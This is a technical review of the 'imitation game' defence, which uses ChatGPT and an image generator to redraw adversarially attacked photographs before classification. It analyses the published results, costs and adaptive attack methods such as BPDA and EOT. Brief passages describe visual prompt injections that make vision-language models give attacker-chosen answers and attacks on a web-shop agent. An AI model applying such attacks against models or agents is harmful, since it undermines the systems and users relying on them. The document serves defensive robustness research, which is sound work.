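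OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) suggests a narrower connection, in which the language model GPT-4 talks to the user in ChatGPT and writes the text prompts that DALL·E 3 takes as input. GPT-4 adds detail to vague requests and rewrites the text to fit OpenAI's rules, for example by describing branded objects in generic terms. *Now add a walrus* (Willison, 2023) also notes that users could not prompt DALL·E 3 directly.

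ChatGPT had a DALL·E editor that could alter parts of an existing picture, but according to TCEA, an educators' association, it worked only on pictures made in ChatGPT, not on a user's own photographs. An attacked photograph from outside therefore most likely reached DALL·E as text alone. This is an inference, because Chang and colleagues do not state the version of DALL·E, and OpenAI may have changed how ChatGPT connects to DALL·E after it published the system card in October 2023.

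In March 2025 OpenAI made a different image generator the default in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) explains that DALL·E is a diffusion model, while the new generator is autoregressive and part of GPT-4o itself. An autoregressive model produces its output piece by piece, predicting each piece from the ones before it. The new generator can take one or more images as input and produce a related or modified one. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) says that it uses details of the uploaded images as context for the new image.

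OpenAI's more recent image generators can take images as well as text. In OpenAI's image tool for developers, the images are optional, and the chat model still rewrites the text prompt before the tool runs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that can block an input image before the system uses it in the final generation.

OpenAI has also been making these models preserve more of the input, which works against the imitation game. OpenAI's *Generate images with high input fidelity* describes a setting that preserves distinctive features of the input, such as faces and logos. For a later model, gpt-image-2, OpenAI disabled the setting because the output already has high fidelity by default. This suits customers who edit photographs, but a builder who wants to remove a perturbation can't lower the fidelity.

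### What an attacker can send along each route

In the text route, a vision-language model V writes a description t, and a generator D draws a picture from t and some random noise r:

t = V(x', π), x̃ = D(t, r).

In the image-feature route, the generator also receives features h, which an encoder E calculates from the attacked picture:

h = E(x'), x̃ = D(t, h, r).

The data-processing inequality implies that the text-route picture can contain information about the attack only if t contains it. A 100-word description is perhaps 130 tokens, the word pieces that language models read and write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it can hold at most 130 × 16.6 ≈ 2,200 bits. A one-step FGSM perturbation moves each of 150,528 colour values up or down, and a complete record of those directions could take 150,528 bits, far more than the description can hold.

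The text can still easily contain a wrong label, which takes only about 10 bits. The text route therefore blocks the perturbation but not a false description of the object, so the attacker has to make V write a false description.

Image features can hold much more information than text. A standard vision transformer cuts a 224 × 224 picture into 196 patches and represents each patch by 768 numbers, for a total of 150,528, the same as the number of colour values in the picture. Features of this size could preserve much of the perturbation, although an encoder may discard it. They also vary smoothly with the input, so an attacker who has the weights of E, D and f can calculate how a small change to a pixel alters the features, the new picture and the classifier's loss. Text interrupts that calculation because words don't vary continuously, so the attacker has to approximate the text step or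 attack V separately.

### One golf ball on both routes

A photograph shows a golf ball lying on grass, with the maker's name printed on the ball. An attacker has used PGD at 8/255 to make the classifier label the photograph "parachute".

On the text route, the chat model might write that a white ball covered in small round dents lies on short grass, with light from the left. Nothing in the description corresponds to the perturbation. If GPT-4 follows OpenAI's rule on branded objects, it also leaves out the maker's name. DALL·E then draws a different ball, with the dents in new places, and the classifier will probably label it "golf ball". To defeat this system, the attacker has to change the description. If the chat model writes "a white egg in the grass", DALL·E draws an egg instead of a golf ball.

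On the image-feature route, the chat model may write the same sentence, but the generator also receives features of the original photograph, so it can reproduce the ball's position, shadow and lettering. This resemblance may help the classifier if the label depends on small details. But an attacker can also shift the features of the ball's surface until the generator produces something closer to folded cloth, and checking the written description would not reveal the change. The attack works only if enough of the change survives the encoder and the generator, which the builder has to test for the particular model.

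### Choosing a route and handling failures

A builder who wants the text route should enforce it in the software, and the safer way is to make two separate requests. In the first, a vision-language model receives the photograph and returns a description. In the second, an image generator receives only that description, in a fresh session. Telling the chatbot to ignore the original pixels is not enough, because the generator may still receive them. OpenAI lets developers force its tool to generate a new picture rather than edit an existing one, but a new picture can still draw on images in the conversation.

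If a hosted system's inner workings are unknown, a simple test can suggest which route it uses. The builder uploads a picture of a few dozen randomly placed dots and asks for a replica. If the dots come back in nearly the same places, the generator almost certainly receives more than a short description. A poor copy is less informative, since a generator may receive the features and fail to use them.

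Developers can no longer run such a test on the published system, because OpenAI removed DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 from its API on 12 May 2026, as Notebookcheck reported. Newer models may not last long either. OpenAI normally promises at least three months' notice before it retires an image model, and it has scheduled the April 2026 version of gpt-image-2 to shut down on 10 February 2027, less than ten months after its release. Changing the generator can alter both the route and the accuracy, so the builder has to repeat the tests each time. An imitator that runs on the builder's own machines avoids this problem, but an attacker may then be able to obtain the same weights.

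The formula x̃ = G(x', π) also works only if G returns a picture, and a commercial service can refuse to produce one. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o's image generator with text prompts modelled on real use, the full system complied with 99.3% of the acceptable requests. It complied with 85.6% of the acceptable requests among prompts that outside testers had written to probe its limits. At launch, the system also did not allow edits to uploaded photographs of children.

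When the imitation step returns no replica of a picture, the program should withhold the label or pass the picture to a person. It should not send the original to the classifier, because an attacker could then bypass the defence by provoking a refusal.

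## Reading the published test of the imitation game

Chang and colleagues tested the imitation game on 100 photographs. The classifier correctly labelled between 94% and 97% of the redrawn pictures under each of seven attacks. How far a builder can rely on these scores depends on the choice of photographs, the precision a sample of 100 allows, and what the attacks were designed to account for.

### The photographs and the classifier

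The photographs come from Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes: tench (a fish), English springer (a dog), cassette player, chain saw, church, French horn, garbage truck, gas pump, golf ball and parachute. The classifier is ViT-Base/16, a vision transformer that works on patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The training set has 9,469 photographs, but the test set has only ten per class because ChatGPT limited the number of requests.

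These classes are easy to tell apart, which makes the test easier for a defence that regenerates images. The springer is the only dog, so a drawing that looks more like a cocker spaniel would probably still get the right label. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which include many dog breeds, the same drawing could get the wrong label.

Chang and colleagues also kept only photographs that the classifier labelled correctly with no attack and no defence. This stops the classifier's ordinary mistakes from affecting the comparison, but a deployed system will meet such pictures too. Let c be the share of all pictures that the bare classifier gets right, s the accuracy on those pictures with the defence in place, and r the share of the classifier's usual mistakes that redrawing happens to correct. Then

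accuracy = c · s + (1 − c) · r.

If c is 0.80 and s is 0.95, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 76% to 96%, depending on r. The published test estimates only s. The difference between s and overall accuracy is probably small for Imagenette, since a modern classifier makes few mistakes on ten distinct classes, but it could be large for a harder task.

### The attacks and the rival defences

Five of the attacks are meant to make an honestly trained classifier give any wrong label. The other two are meant to make a copy with a backdoor give one particular label.

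| Attack | Change to the picture | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, PGD, APGD | small changes to all pixels | limit of 8/255 |
| DI²-FGSM | small changes to all pixels, found with random resizing or padding at each step | limit of 8/255 |
| "OnePixel" | five square patches | 15 × 15 pixels each |
| BadNet | a white square with the text "AI", in the bottom-right corner | 32 × 32 pixels, 10% of training data poisoned |
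| BadNet with PGD | the white square plus small changes to all pixels | as above |

DI²-FGSM is the most likely to survive a defence, because its random transformations favour perturbations that still work after the picture is resized or shifted. But redrawing an object changes a picture far more than resizing does.

The name "OnePixel" is misleading here. Su and colleagues, who introduced the attack, changed at most five pixels. Five 15 × 15 squares cover up to 1,125 pixels, about 2.2% of the picture, and can touch as many as 20 of the classifier's 196 patches. The result therefore applies to an attack with small visible squares, which are harder to remove by compression or light noise than a few stray pixels.

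The rival defences are JPEG compression and the diffusion purifier DiffPure, each in a weak and a strong version. JPEG used quality settings of 25 and 5, both far below what people normally use for photographs. For DiffPure, Chang and colleagues give noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.3, but not the scale of the colour values. If the scale runs from −1 to 1, even the strong version is lighter than DiffPure's usual ImageNet setting of about 0.46, and the comparison could understate what DiffPure can do. If it runs from 0 to 1, 0.3 is equivalent to 0.6 on the −1 to 1 scale, and the strong version is heavier than usual. Anyone repeating the comparison should try several noise levels and report the best one.

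### The reported scores

The table shows accuracy for the undefended classifier, the strong versions of the two rival defenses, and the imitation game. The four white-box attacks are the ones that use the classifier's gradients.

| Defence | White-box attacks | "OnePixel" | Backdoor attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to about 30% | 34% | 0% to about 30% |
| Strong JPEG | about 40–60% | 35–54% | 0% |
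| Strong DiffPure | about 85–90% | 35–54% | 0% |
| Imitation | 94–97% | 94–97% | 94% and 96% |

In the table, the range for the bare classifier covers the white-box and backdoor attacks together, and 35–54% covers both rivals. The figures come from the text of the paper's later version. They do not appear in the text of the first version, which Chang and colleagues posted on 31 January 2025 under a slightly different title. The later abstract adds a claim that the method "consistently neutralises" both kinds of attack.

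Imitation's lead is largest when the attack is visible. Strong JPEG and strong DiffPure are only slightly or moderately better than no defence against the patches, and they fail completely against the corner trigger. DiffPure is close behind imitation against the faint white-box perturbations.

### How precise a score from 100 pictures is

A score of 94 out of 100 is an estimate of the accuracy that the system would reach on many more pictures of the same kind. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion, is

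( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ),

where p is the observed proportion, n is the number of pictures and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 94 correct out of 100 it runs from 87.5% to 97.2%, and for 90 out of 100 from 82.6% to 94.5%. The two intervals overlap considerably.

The two defences were tested on the same photographs, so a paired test is more informative than the overlap between their intervals, which does not settle the comparison. The test uses only the photographs on which one defence succeeded and the other failed. If imitation and DiffPure were equally good, each of these photographs would be equally likely to favour either one. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

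The number of disagreements depends on whether the two defences fail on the same pictures. The accuracy figures do not show this, but they do limit the possibilities. The reported ranges allow a gap of 4 to 12 points on the white-box attacks, and the next table gives calculations for three possible cases.

| Correct out of 100: imitation, DiffPure | p-value if imitation fails only where DiffPure also fails | p-value if they never fail on the same picture |
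|---|---|---|
| 94, 90 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| 96, 88 | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| 97, 85 | 0.0005 | 0.008 |

A 4-point gap could be due to chance however the failures overlap, and a 12-point gap is very unlikely to be. Whether the middle gap could be chance depends on the overlap, so a reader would need the result for each picture. A new test would need roughly 200 to 800 pictures, depending on the overlap, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 94% and 90%.

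The four white-box attacks use the same 100 pictures, so their 400 combined results are not independent. If ChatGPT tends to draw the French horn in one picture badly, imitation may fail on that picture under all four attacks.

The other gaps are too large for chance to explain. Imitation leads both JPEG and DiffPure by at least 40 points on the patch attack, and it leads strong JPEG by more than 30 points on the white-box attacks. Sampling error makes only the lead over DiffPure on faint perturbations less certain.

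These calculations account only for chance in which pictures were sampled, not for how accuracy might differ with other classes, other versions of ChatGPT or other attacks.

### How the backdoor scores were counted

For the backdoor attacks, Chang and colleagues leave out pictures that already belong to the class the attacker wants. This is sensible, because a backdoor that makes the classifier label every picture "church" would otherwise count as successful on the real churches. With ten pictures per class, this leaves 90 to test on.

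On 90 pictures, 94% and 96% probably mean 85 and 86 correct answers, so the two attacks differ by one picture. The Wilson interval for 85 out of 90 is 87.6% to 97.6%. The interval for the rivals' score of 0 out of 90 reaches only 4.1%, so the contrast is very clear for this trigger. But the test used only one trigger in one corner, a white square with lettering unrelated to the object in the picture.

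Accuracy alone also does not show why the remaining four or five pictures were misclassified. The backdoor may have survived, or ChatGPT may have drawn an unconvincing chain saw. Reporting the share of pictures that receive the attacker's label would separate these cases.

Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, report both figures for a related problem. They attacked ImageBind, a model that represents pictures and text in a common form, and had a second model redraw each picture from ImageBind's output. Without a defence, 62% of the redrawn pictures received the attacker's label. Using an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it, as a purifier cut this to 0%. But the system was still inaccurate, with only 18% of the pictures receiving the correct label, compared with 42% for unattacked pictures without a defence.

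### One drawing or several

An image generator can produce a different picture each time it gets the same request. The experimental setup does not mention repeated drawings, so the scores probably come from one drawing per photograph. If so, readers cannot tell from the scores whether the failures come from a few difficult photographs or from an occasional bad drawing, which could happen with any photograph.

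The distinction matters if an attacker can submit the same picture many times. If each drawing has an independent 5% chance of getting a wrong label, the chance of at least one wrong label in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If instead the same 5% of photographs fail every time, resubmitting any of the other 95% doesn't help the attacker.

Several drawings can also help the defender. Akbarian and colleagues purified each attacked picture with a variational autoencoder, which adds some randomness to the compressed version. One purified copy per picture gave the correct label 22% of the time, and a majority vote over ten copies gave 43%. Using more than about ten copies added little. The attacked pictures came from an existing benchmark, so they were not designed to defeat the purifier, and ImageBind is a very different system from ChatGPT. Still, the gain is large enough to justify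 testing the imitation game with several drawings per photograph and reporting how often they disagree.

### What the attacks were aimed at

All seven attacks were fixed attacks. In the paper, "white-box" means full knowledge of the classifier, but not of ChatGPT or the image generator.

The high scores on faint perturbations are therefore evidence about transfer. Noise designed to confuse one vision transformer rarely stopped ChatGPT from recognising a church or a golf ball and drawing another. Zhao and colleagues give a similar explanation for their image editor's success: perturbations made for one model often fail on a model with a different design.

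The attacks may even have had no effect on the imitator. If redrawing went wrong 4.5% of the time whether or not the picture had been attacked, scores on samples of 100 would typically vary by about two points either side of 95.5%, which easily accounts for a spread of 94% to 97%. Checking this requires comparing the scores with accuracy on redrawn clean pictures, but Chang and colleagues report only a "minimal decline" there and give no number.

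Even the patch attack targeted only the bare classifier. Running it against the whole pipeline would be possible but would take a lot of computation, because each picture could require up to 40,000 drawings, one per candidate. The entire published test needed only about 700 drawings for its seven attacks, assuming one per photograph. The attack would be easier with an imitator that needs less computation or a search method that needs fewer attempts.

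The setup also does not specify the number of steps or the step size for PGD. This matters less than it would in an adaptive test, because the attacks clearly worked on the undefended classifier, and more steps against that classifier would not necessarily produce a perturbation that misleads ChatGPT.

### The limits that the authors state

Chang and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and a small, controlled laboratory test. They leave it to future research to determine whether more sophisticated attacks could get through the imitation step. That is a major gap for a method they propose as a universal defence, because resisting fixed attacks is only a first test.

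They also acknowledge that they did not test the defence on completely unknown objects. All ten Imagenette classes are familiar things, so the results are weak evidence for specialised tasks where the imitator might not recognise the object even without an attack.

Their remaining concern is that rules intended to limit disinformation could restrict what a generative model may imitate. Such rules are unlikely to have much effect on images of churches and golf balls, but they might affect pictures of identifiable people or official documents. The setup does not specify how to score a refusal, and a new test should count refusals separately from wrong labels.

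### The state of replication

Web searches up to October 2026, including searches for citing papers, found no replication of the imitation game and no adaptive attack on it. Such searches can miss theses, unpublished work and papers that mention the method only in passing, so a replication or attack may exist. The evidence found so far on this method comes from one team's work with 100 photographs.

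The closest larger test uses a different kind of purifier, an instruction-following image editor that works directly from the input and tries to restore it. Besides their editing tests on protected pictures, Zhao and colleagues placed this editor in front of a classifier and tested it on 1,024 ImageNet photographs, using AutoAttack with a limit of 4/255. With a sample of that size, a measured accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about 2 points either way, compared with about 6 points for a sample of 100. But the attack did not calculate gradients through the editor, and its limit was half the one in the imitation test. The experiment therefore cannot replace a larger test of the imitation game and, like the imitation test, does not show how well its defense works against adaptive attackers.

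OpenAI has withdrawn DALL·E from developers, so an exact replication may no longer be possible, and a new test would probably use a different imitator. To make the new results comparable with later ones, the researchers would need to publish the model version, the date, the full prompt, the number of drawings per photograph and the label given to each drawing.

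## Measuring what regeneration does to clean images

Because the defence redraws every picture, a builder should measure what redrawing costs on clean ones before running any attack. Suppose redrawing lowers accuracy on clean pictures by L and raises it on attacked pictures by B. If attackers send a share p of all pictures, the defence reduces the total number of errors only when

p · B > (1 − p) · L.

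If regeneration lowers accuracy on clean images by 3 points (L) and raises accuracy on attacked images by 90 points (B), it reduces total errors only when attacks make up more than about 3.2% of the traffic. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the break-even share falls to about 0.03%. Chang and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy on clean images from ten distinct classes, but L could be much larger on a harder task.

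### Errors to look for

| Error | Example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Changed class | a malamute comes back as a husky | labels before and after redrawing |
| Altered text | a price or name changes | share of characters that differ |
| Wrong count | an extra person appears in a crowd | difference in the number of objects |
| Moved object | a tree shifts or disappears | overlap between the old and new outlines |
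| Refusal | the service returns no picture | share of requests without a picture |
| Misread drawing | a correct drawing gets a wrong label | accuracy on drawings that a person judges correct |

Text, counts and positions matter most when a later program uses them, but they can also determine the class. For example, the badge may be the only visible difference between two car models.

OpenAI measured GPT-4o's refusals with text prompts, so the rate for uploaded photographs may differ. OpenAI also offers a less restrictive alternative to the standard filter for its gpt-image-1 model, so a builder should measure refusals with the setting that the finished system will use.

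### Damage to text

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localize and Neutralize*, tested whether DiffPure protects vision-language models from visual prompt injections, in which a perturbation makes the model give a response the attacker has chosen. Without a defence, one set of attacks had average success rates of 90.5% to 99.6%, depending on the model. DiffPure reduced this to 0% for all three models and all five attacker goals.

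Purification also damaged the text in clean images. In one test question, the model had to add the prices of two bottles of wine, 139.99 and 109.99. It gave the correct total of 249.98 from the original image and 233.98 from the purified one. A wrong total is worse than an illegible price because nothing in the answer suggests a problem.

Both pictures come from MM-Vet, a collection of questions that test several skills. Zhang and colleagues report that DiffPure lowers scores most on reading text, but they show the scores only in a chart. DiffPure's low scores on TextVQA also suggest that it makes text harder for models to read. Zhang and colleagues' own defence blanks out the 5% of image tokens with the most influence on the answer. It lowered one model's overall score from 62.3 to 56.8, and they report that it did substantially better than DiffPure.

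An imitator may make different mistakes with text than a diffusion purifier does. On the text route, the imitator can reproduce lettering only if the description quotes it. Newer image models also write more legibly than a diffusion purifier. *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?* (Sun, Yin and Dong, 2026) found that Google's Nano Banana 2 made text easier to read, but in one example, short prompts produced errors in actors' names that longer prompts avoided.

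### How far image models depart from the original

Several teams have given image models damaged photographs and asked for clean versions. They usually compare the result with an undamaged original by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / e),

where e is the typical (root-mean-square) error per colour value. Higher is closer. A perturbation that moves every value by 8 levels gives 30.1 decibels.

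*A Preliminary Study for GPT-4o on Image Restoration* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on six collections of photographs with problems such as rain, haze and reflections, using a prompt to keep the result aligned with the input. GPT-4o scored between 11.9 and 15.7 decibels, while networks trained for each task scored between 20.9 and 30.1. GPT-4o's scores correspond to errors of roughly 42 to 65 levels, five to eight times the usual 8-level attack. In one example, the damaged photograph was closer to the original than GPT-4o's restoration was.

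GPT-4o changed the proportions of some pictures, removed a roadside tree from one and cropped out part of a playground in another. *An Empirical Study of GPT-4o Image Generation Capabilities* (2025) also found that it changed background colours and object shapes. But PSNR drops sharply when a whole picture shifts by a few pixels, even if every object is intact. A low PSNR therefore rules out uses that depend on exact positions, but it does not show that a classifier would fail.

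Counting changes in content is more informative. Sun and colleagues gave 35 pictures to Nano Banana 2 with each of 12 prompts and counted severe departures from the input, such as added objects or badly distorted shapes. Prompts that asked for fidelity produced an average of 0.5 such cases per 35 pictures (1.4%), compared with two (5.7%) for prompts that didn't. The imitation-game prompt asks the model to preserve the object's defining characteristics but not the rest of the scene, so its rate might lie between the two. Clean photographs should cause fewer errors than damaged ones because the model has less to infer.

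These guesses tend towards the typical or attractive. Zuo, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Nano Banana Pro a Low-Level Vision All-Rounder?* that the model often added vivid blue skies to overcast scenes when asked to remove haze. A similar tendency could turn an unusual member of one breed into a typical member of another, though none of these studies counted such cases.

People may not notice these changes unless someone tells them what to check. In the study by Sun and colleagues, twenty participants rated the overall visual quality of five models' results. They gave Nano Banana 2 the highest average score and rarely marked it down for shifted colours or altered backgrounds. A builder should instead give reviewers the original and ask specific questions, such as whether the number of people is the same.

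### How a classifier reads generated pictures

A drawing can show the right object and still get the wrong label, because the classifier learned from photographs. For easy classes, the published imitation scores limit how often this could have happened. In the earlier formula, accuracy ≈ q · a, q is the share of drawings that show the right object, and a is the share of those that the classifier labels correctly. Since q cannot exceed 1, a score of 94% means a was at least about 0.94.

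Results may be much worse with other generators and tasks, as they were in the ImageBind experiment by Akbarian and colleagues, though their accuracy figures don't separate badly generated images from good ones that were misclassified.

A builder can separate recognition errors from drawing errors by generating pictures from the correct class names, with no input photograph. Any errors that remain come from the drawing or from how the classifier labels it. If the classifier labels 98% of these pictures correctly but only 85% of redrawn photographs, most of the loss probably comes from how the imitator interprets the photograph.

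### Testing on classes that look alike

Most of these errors don't lower accuracy when there are only ten distinct classes, because a drawing can be wrong in many ways and still be closest to the right class. Suppose 30% of drawings show the right kind of animal but lose the marks that identify its breed, and the classifier then picks at random among five similar breeds. It will be wrong on four fifths of those drawings, which lowers accuracy by 24 points. The same drawings would cause no errors in Imagenette because it has only one dog breed.

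A more demanding test could use ten groups of five similar classes, such as related dog breeds or models of aircraft, with 20 photographs per class. That makes 1,000 photographs, which should include ones that the classifier gets wrong. The builder would then:

1. Record the classifier's label for every original photograph.
2. Redraw each photograph five times in separate sessions, with the same model version, prompt and settings. OpenAI sets its GPT-Image-2.6 models to the highest level of planning by default, so the builder should choose and record that setting too.
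3. Count separately the labels that redrawing spoils and the labels that it corrects. The difference between the two is the change in accuracy.
4. Have someone who knows the classes label a random sample of drawings without seeing the originals. Their accuracy estimates q, and the classifier's accuracy on the drawings they get right estimates a.

Repeated drawings show whether failures belong to particular photographs or occur at random. Let P be overall accuracy and P₂ the chance that two drawings of the same photograph are both labelled correctly. The correlation between them is

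ρ = (P₂ − P²) / (P(1 − P)).

If P is 0.90 and P₂ is 0.86, ρ is about 0.56. Failures would then be concentrated in certain photographs, so a majority vote over several drawings would help less than if each drawing failed independently.

Extra drawings also make the estimate of accuracy more precise, but less so than extra photographs. With n photographs and k drawings of each, the standard error is

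√( P(1 − P)/n · (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k ).

For P = 0.90, n = 1,000 and ρ = 0.56, making five drawings of each photograph instead of one narrows the 95% margin of error only from about 1.9 percentage points to 1.5. Using 5,000 photographs with one drawing each would reduce it to 0.8.

Sun and colleagues also ran each of four prompts three times, but their statistical test does not measure how much individual pictures vary between runs. The Friedman test ranks the three runs on each picture and checks whether one run ranks consistently higher than the others. All three runs used the same settings, so there is no reason to expect a consistent winner, even if individual pictures change a great deal. Only 2 of the 24 tests found a difference, close to the one or so expected by chance. Sun and colleagues did see large changes in colour and structure between runs on difficult pictures.

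### Is the drawing necessary?

The imitator could name a golf ball instead of drawing it. This would avoid errors in the drawing and misclassifications of it, and would probably be faster. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, an undefended vision-language model took 3.28 seconds on average to respond, much less than it typically takes to generate a picture.

By the data-processing inequality, the drawing adds no information about the object, but the classifier may use the available information better than the chatbot does. For example, a chatbot that has never seen a manufacturer's part numbers might still copy a gear's tooth count and hole positions, and a classifier trained on the manufacturer's 500 types of gear could then identify the part. This is the best case for drawing, but it depends on exact counts and positions, which image models often change. The chatbot might also be able to name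 the part directly if it were shown a labelled picture of each gear.

Some systems accept only pictures, such as a certified inspection program that the owner may not modify, so the defense has to supply one. If the program only returns a label, though, the builder could ask the chatbot for the class and pass the program a stored, clean photograph of that class instead of a new drawing. A new drawing is useful here only if it preserves something that the chatbot's label leaves out.

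Some systems return more than a label, such as the number of people in a scene or the outline of a tumour. These systems cannot work from a class name alone, and a freely redrawn picture may add a person or move the outline, so restoration suits them better.

A regenerated image can also help a person check the system. An inspector who sees an egg next to a photograph of a golf ball will notice the mistake immediately. The word "egg" would reveal the same mistake more simply, so the regenerated image is mainly useful for objects whose names the inspector does not know.

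A simple control experiment can test whether the drawing step is worth including. The builder gives the same attacked pictures to the same version of the imitator twice. The first time, the imitator chooses a label from the classifier's list. The second time, it draws the object and the classifier labels the drawing. Both prompts should ask for the same careful look at the object, and if the defence takes a vote over five drawings, the direct method should get five answers. The builder should run the comparison on clean pictures as well.

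Suppose that, out of 1,000 attacked pictures, only the direct answer is right on 70 and only the drawing is right on 20. The direct answer is then 5 points more accurate, a gap far too large to be due to chance, and the builder should drop the drawing unless the system needs it for another purpose. If the two methods do equally well, the protection probably comes from the imitator recognising the object, not from redrawing it. A clear win for the drawing would be good evidence that the classifier uses details that the imitator can copy but not name. Imagenette is unlikely to show such a win, because a modern chatbot probably recognises nearly every church and golf ball in it.

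### Price and delay

OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare* lists prices of $30 per million output image tokens, $8 per million input image tokens and $5 per million text tokens. The earlier GPT Image 2 has the same rates, but OpenAI warns that its cost calculator for that model does not predict how many tokens the newer one uses. The best available guide to cost is therefore the price per image for older models. OpenAI's *GPT Image 1* gives such prices directly, and Yingtu AI's *GPT Image 2 API Price* (2026) quotes OpenAI's examples for GPT Image 2.

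Nano Banana 2 costs $60 per million output tokens, according to two Google price lists quoted in *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Preview*, a post on Google's developer forum. The Rogue Marketing, a third-party site, lists 1,120 tokens for a 1024 × 1024 pixel image and a half-price rate for batch jobs.

| Model and quality | Price per 1024 × 1024 picture | 10,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1, low | $0.011 | $110 |
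| GPT Image 1, medium | $0.042 | $420 |
| GPT Image 1, high | $0.167 | $1,670 |
| GPT Image 2, low | $0.006 | $60 |
| GPT Image 2, medium | $0.053 | $530 |
| GPT Image 2, high | $0.211 | $2,110 |
| Nano Banana 2 | $0.067 | $670 |
| Nano Banana 2, batch | $0.034 | $340 |

The table excludes input costs. At OpenAI's current rates, the imitation-game prompt adds about $5 per 10,000 pictures, and the uploaded photographs add $80 per 10,000 for every 1,000 tokens each one uses. Making five drawings per photograph multiplies the total cost by five. Redrawing 10,000 pictures a day at medium quality with GPT Image 2 would cost about $193,000 a year for the output alone.

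OpenAI's page for GPT-Image-2.5 Flare doesn't list a typical delay. Atlas Cloud (2026), a reseller, puts the delay for GPT Image 2 at 15 to 30 seconds. In 2025, Yang and colleagues measured an average of 82 seconds for GPT-4o and 15 seconds for Google's Gemini 2.0. At 15 to 30 seconds each, regenerating 10,000 images one after another would take 42 to 83 hours. The one-step purifier OSCP takes 0.1 seconds per image, so it would process the same set in about 17 minutes.

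Sending many requests at once shortens the total time but not the wait for each image. OpenAI limits GPT-Image-2.5 Flare to between 5 and 250 images a minute, depending on the customer's usage tier, so 10,000 images take at least 33 hours at the lowest limit and 40 minutes at the highest. Such delays could be acceptable for sorting an archive overnight, but even a 15-second wait per image is too long for uses such as reading road signs from a moving car.

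## Testing with attacks that differentiate through the generator

A regeneration defence has to be tested against an attacker who knows about it. In the most demanding test, the evaluator has the weights of both the classifier f and the generator G, and can differentiate through both. This is possible for diffusion purifiers with public weights, but not for ChatGPT and other closed imitators, which need other methods of attack. The evidence here therefore comes from defences related to the imitation game. In tests of this kind, one purifier's score fell from over 90% to under 5%.

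### Three ways to calculate the attacker's gradient

Write r for the random noise that G uses and z = G(x'; r) for the purified picture. PGD and AutoAttack need the gradient of the loss with respect to the incoming picture x', and the chain rule gives it:

∇L = J_G(x')ᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z), y).

J_G(x') is a large table of how much each colour value of z changes when each colour value of x' changes. For a diffusion purifier, it is the product of one such table per denoising step.

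These full gradients are exact in principle but hard to compute. Kang, Song and Li (2023) point out in *DiffAttack* that DiffPure runs a deep network hundreds of times, which puts thousands of layers between the picture and the label. Ordinary software stores the intermediate results of every layer and runs out of memory. Their program stores only the image after each denoising step, then works backwards, rebuilding each step's intermediate results and discarding them before moving to the next. Its memory use stays almost constant for up to 1,000 steps. Multiplying the derivatives of so many layers can still shrink the gradient to almost nothing or make it explode. When this happens, the attack fails because it has no useful direction to follow, and the defence looks stronger than it is.

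BPDA avoids the problem by running the real purifier forwards and a substitute H backwards:

∇L ≈ J_H(x')ᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z), y), still evaluated at z = G(x'; r).

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the generator G on the forward pass but computes gradients through a differentiable substitute, H. The simplest H returns its input unchanged, so its Jacobian J_H is the identity and drops out of the gradient formula. A network trained to copy G is a better substitute. BPDA gives misleading results when H behaves differently from G.

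EOT deals with randomness. A perturbation that works for one draw of r may fail for the next, so the attacker averages over K draws:

∇L ≈ (1/K) · Σₖ ∇L(f(G(x'; rₖ)), y).

The random error in EOT's average over K draws shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many draws. EOT gives misleading results when K is too small. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found that earlier tests had used few draws because standard attack programs ran them one after another. Their own tests ran up to 128 draws in parallel on CIFAR-10.

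Räber and colleagues show why an evaluator should try more than one kind of gradient. They attacked three learned compression models placed in front of ResNet50, using ten PGD steps and a perturbation limit of 4/255. Hyperprior is designed to stay close to the original pixels, while HiFiC and CRDR (at its high-realism setting) are also designed to produce natural-looking pictures. These models use no random noise, so EOT was unnecessary.

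| Defence | Fixed attack | Full gradients | BPDA, unchanged input | BPDA, trained copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 48.76% | 78.84% | 10.94% | 0.98% |
| HiFiC | 59.52% | 11.83% | 44.65% | 24.04% |
| CRDR | 59.80% | 35.88% | 56.36% | 47.62% |

Hyperprior looks almost unbreakable when attacked with full gradients, but BPDA breaks it almost completely. In the table, its accuracy is higher under full gradients than under the fixed attack. An attacker who knows more can always fall back on the fixed attack, so the higher accuracy means that the gradients are not guiding the attack. Räber and colleagues confirmed this by replacing Hyperprior's gradients with random numbers, which made almost no difference. For HiFiC and CRDR, full gradients are the strongest attack, and testing only with BPDA would overstate their robustness.

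### Averaging over defences the attacker does not know

EOT can also average over image transformations that the attacker expects a picture to pass through. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) used this against an agent, a vision-language model that reads a web-shop page and picks one of five products. The attacker alters the photo of a wrong product by up to 64/255, which is visible, and optimises the change to survive random JPEG compression, resizing, noise and blur. They compared a diffusion purifier with JPEG compression, coarser colours and added noise, at settings that reduced clean accuracy no more than the purifier did. Accuracy under attack was 40.0% with the best simple transformation and 85.0% with the purifier. The attacker did not know about the purifier, so the 85.0% is weak evidence of robustness to an adaptive attack.

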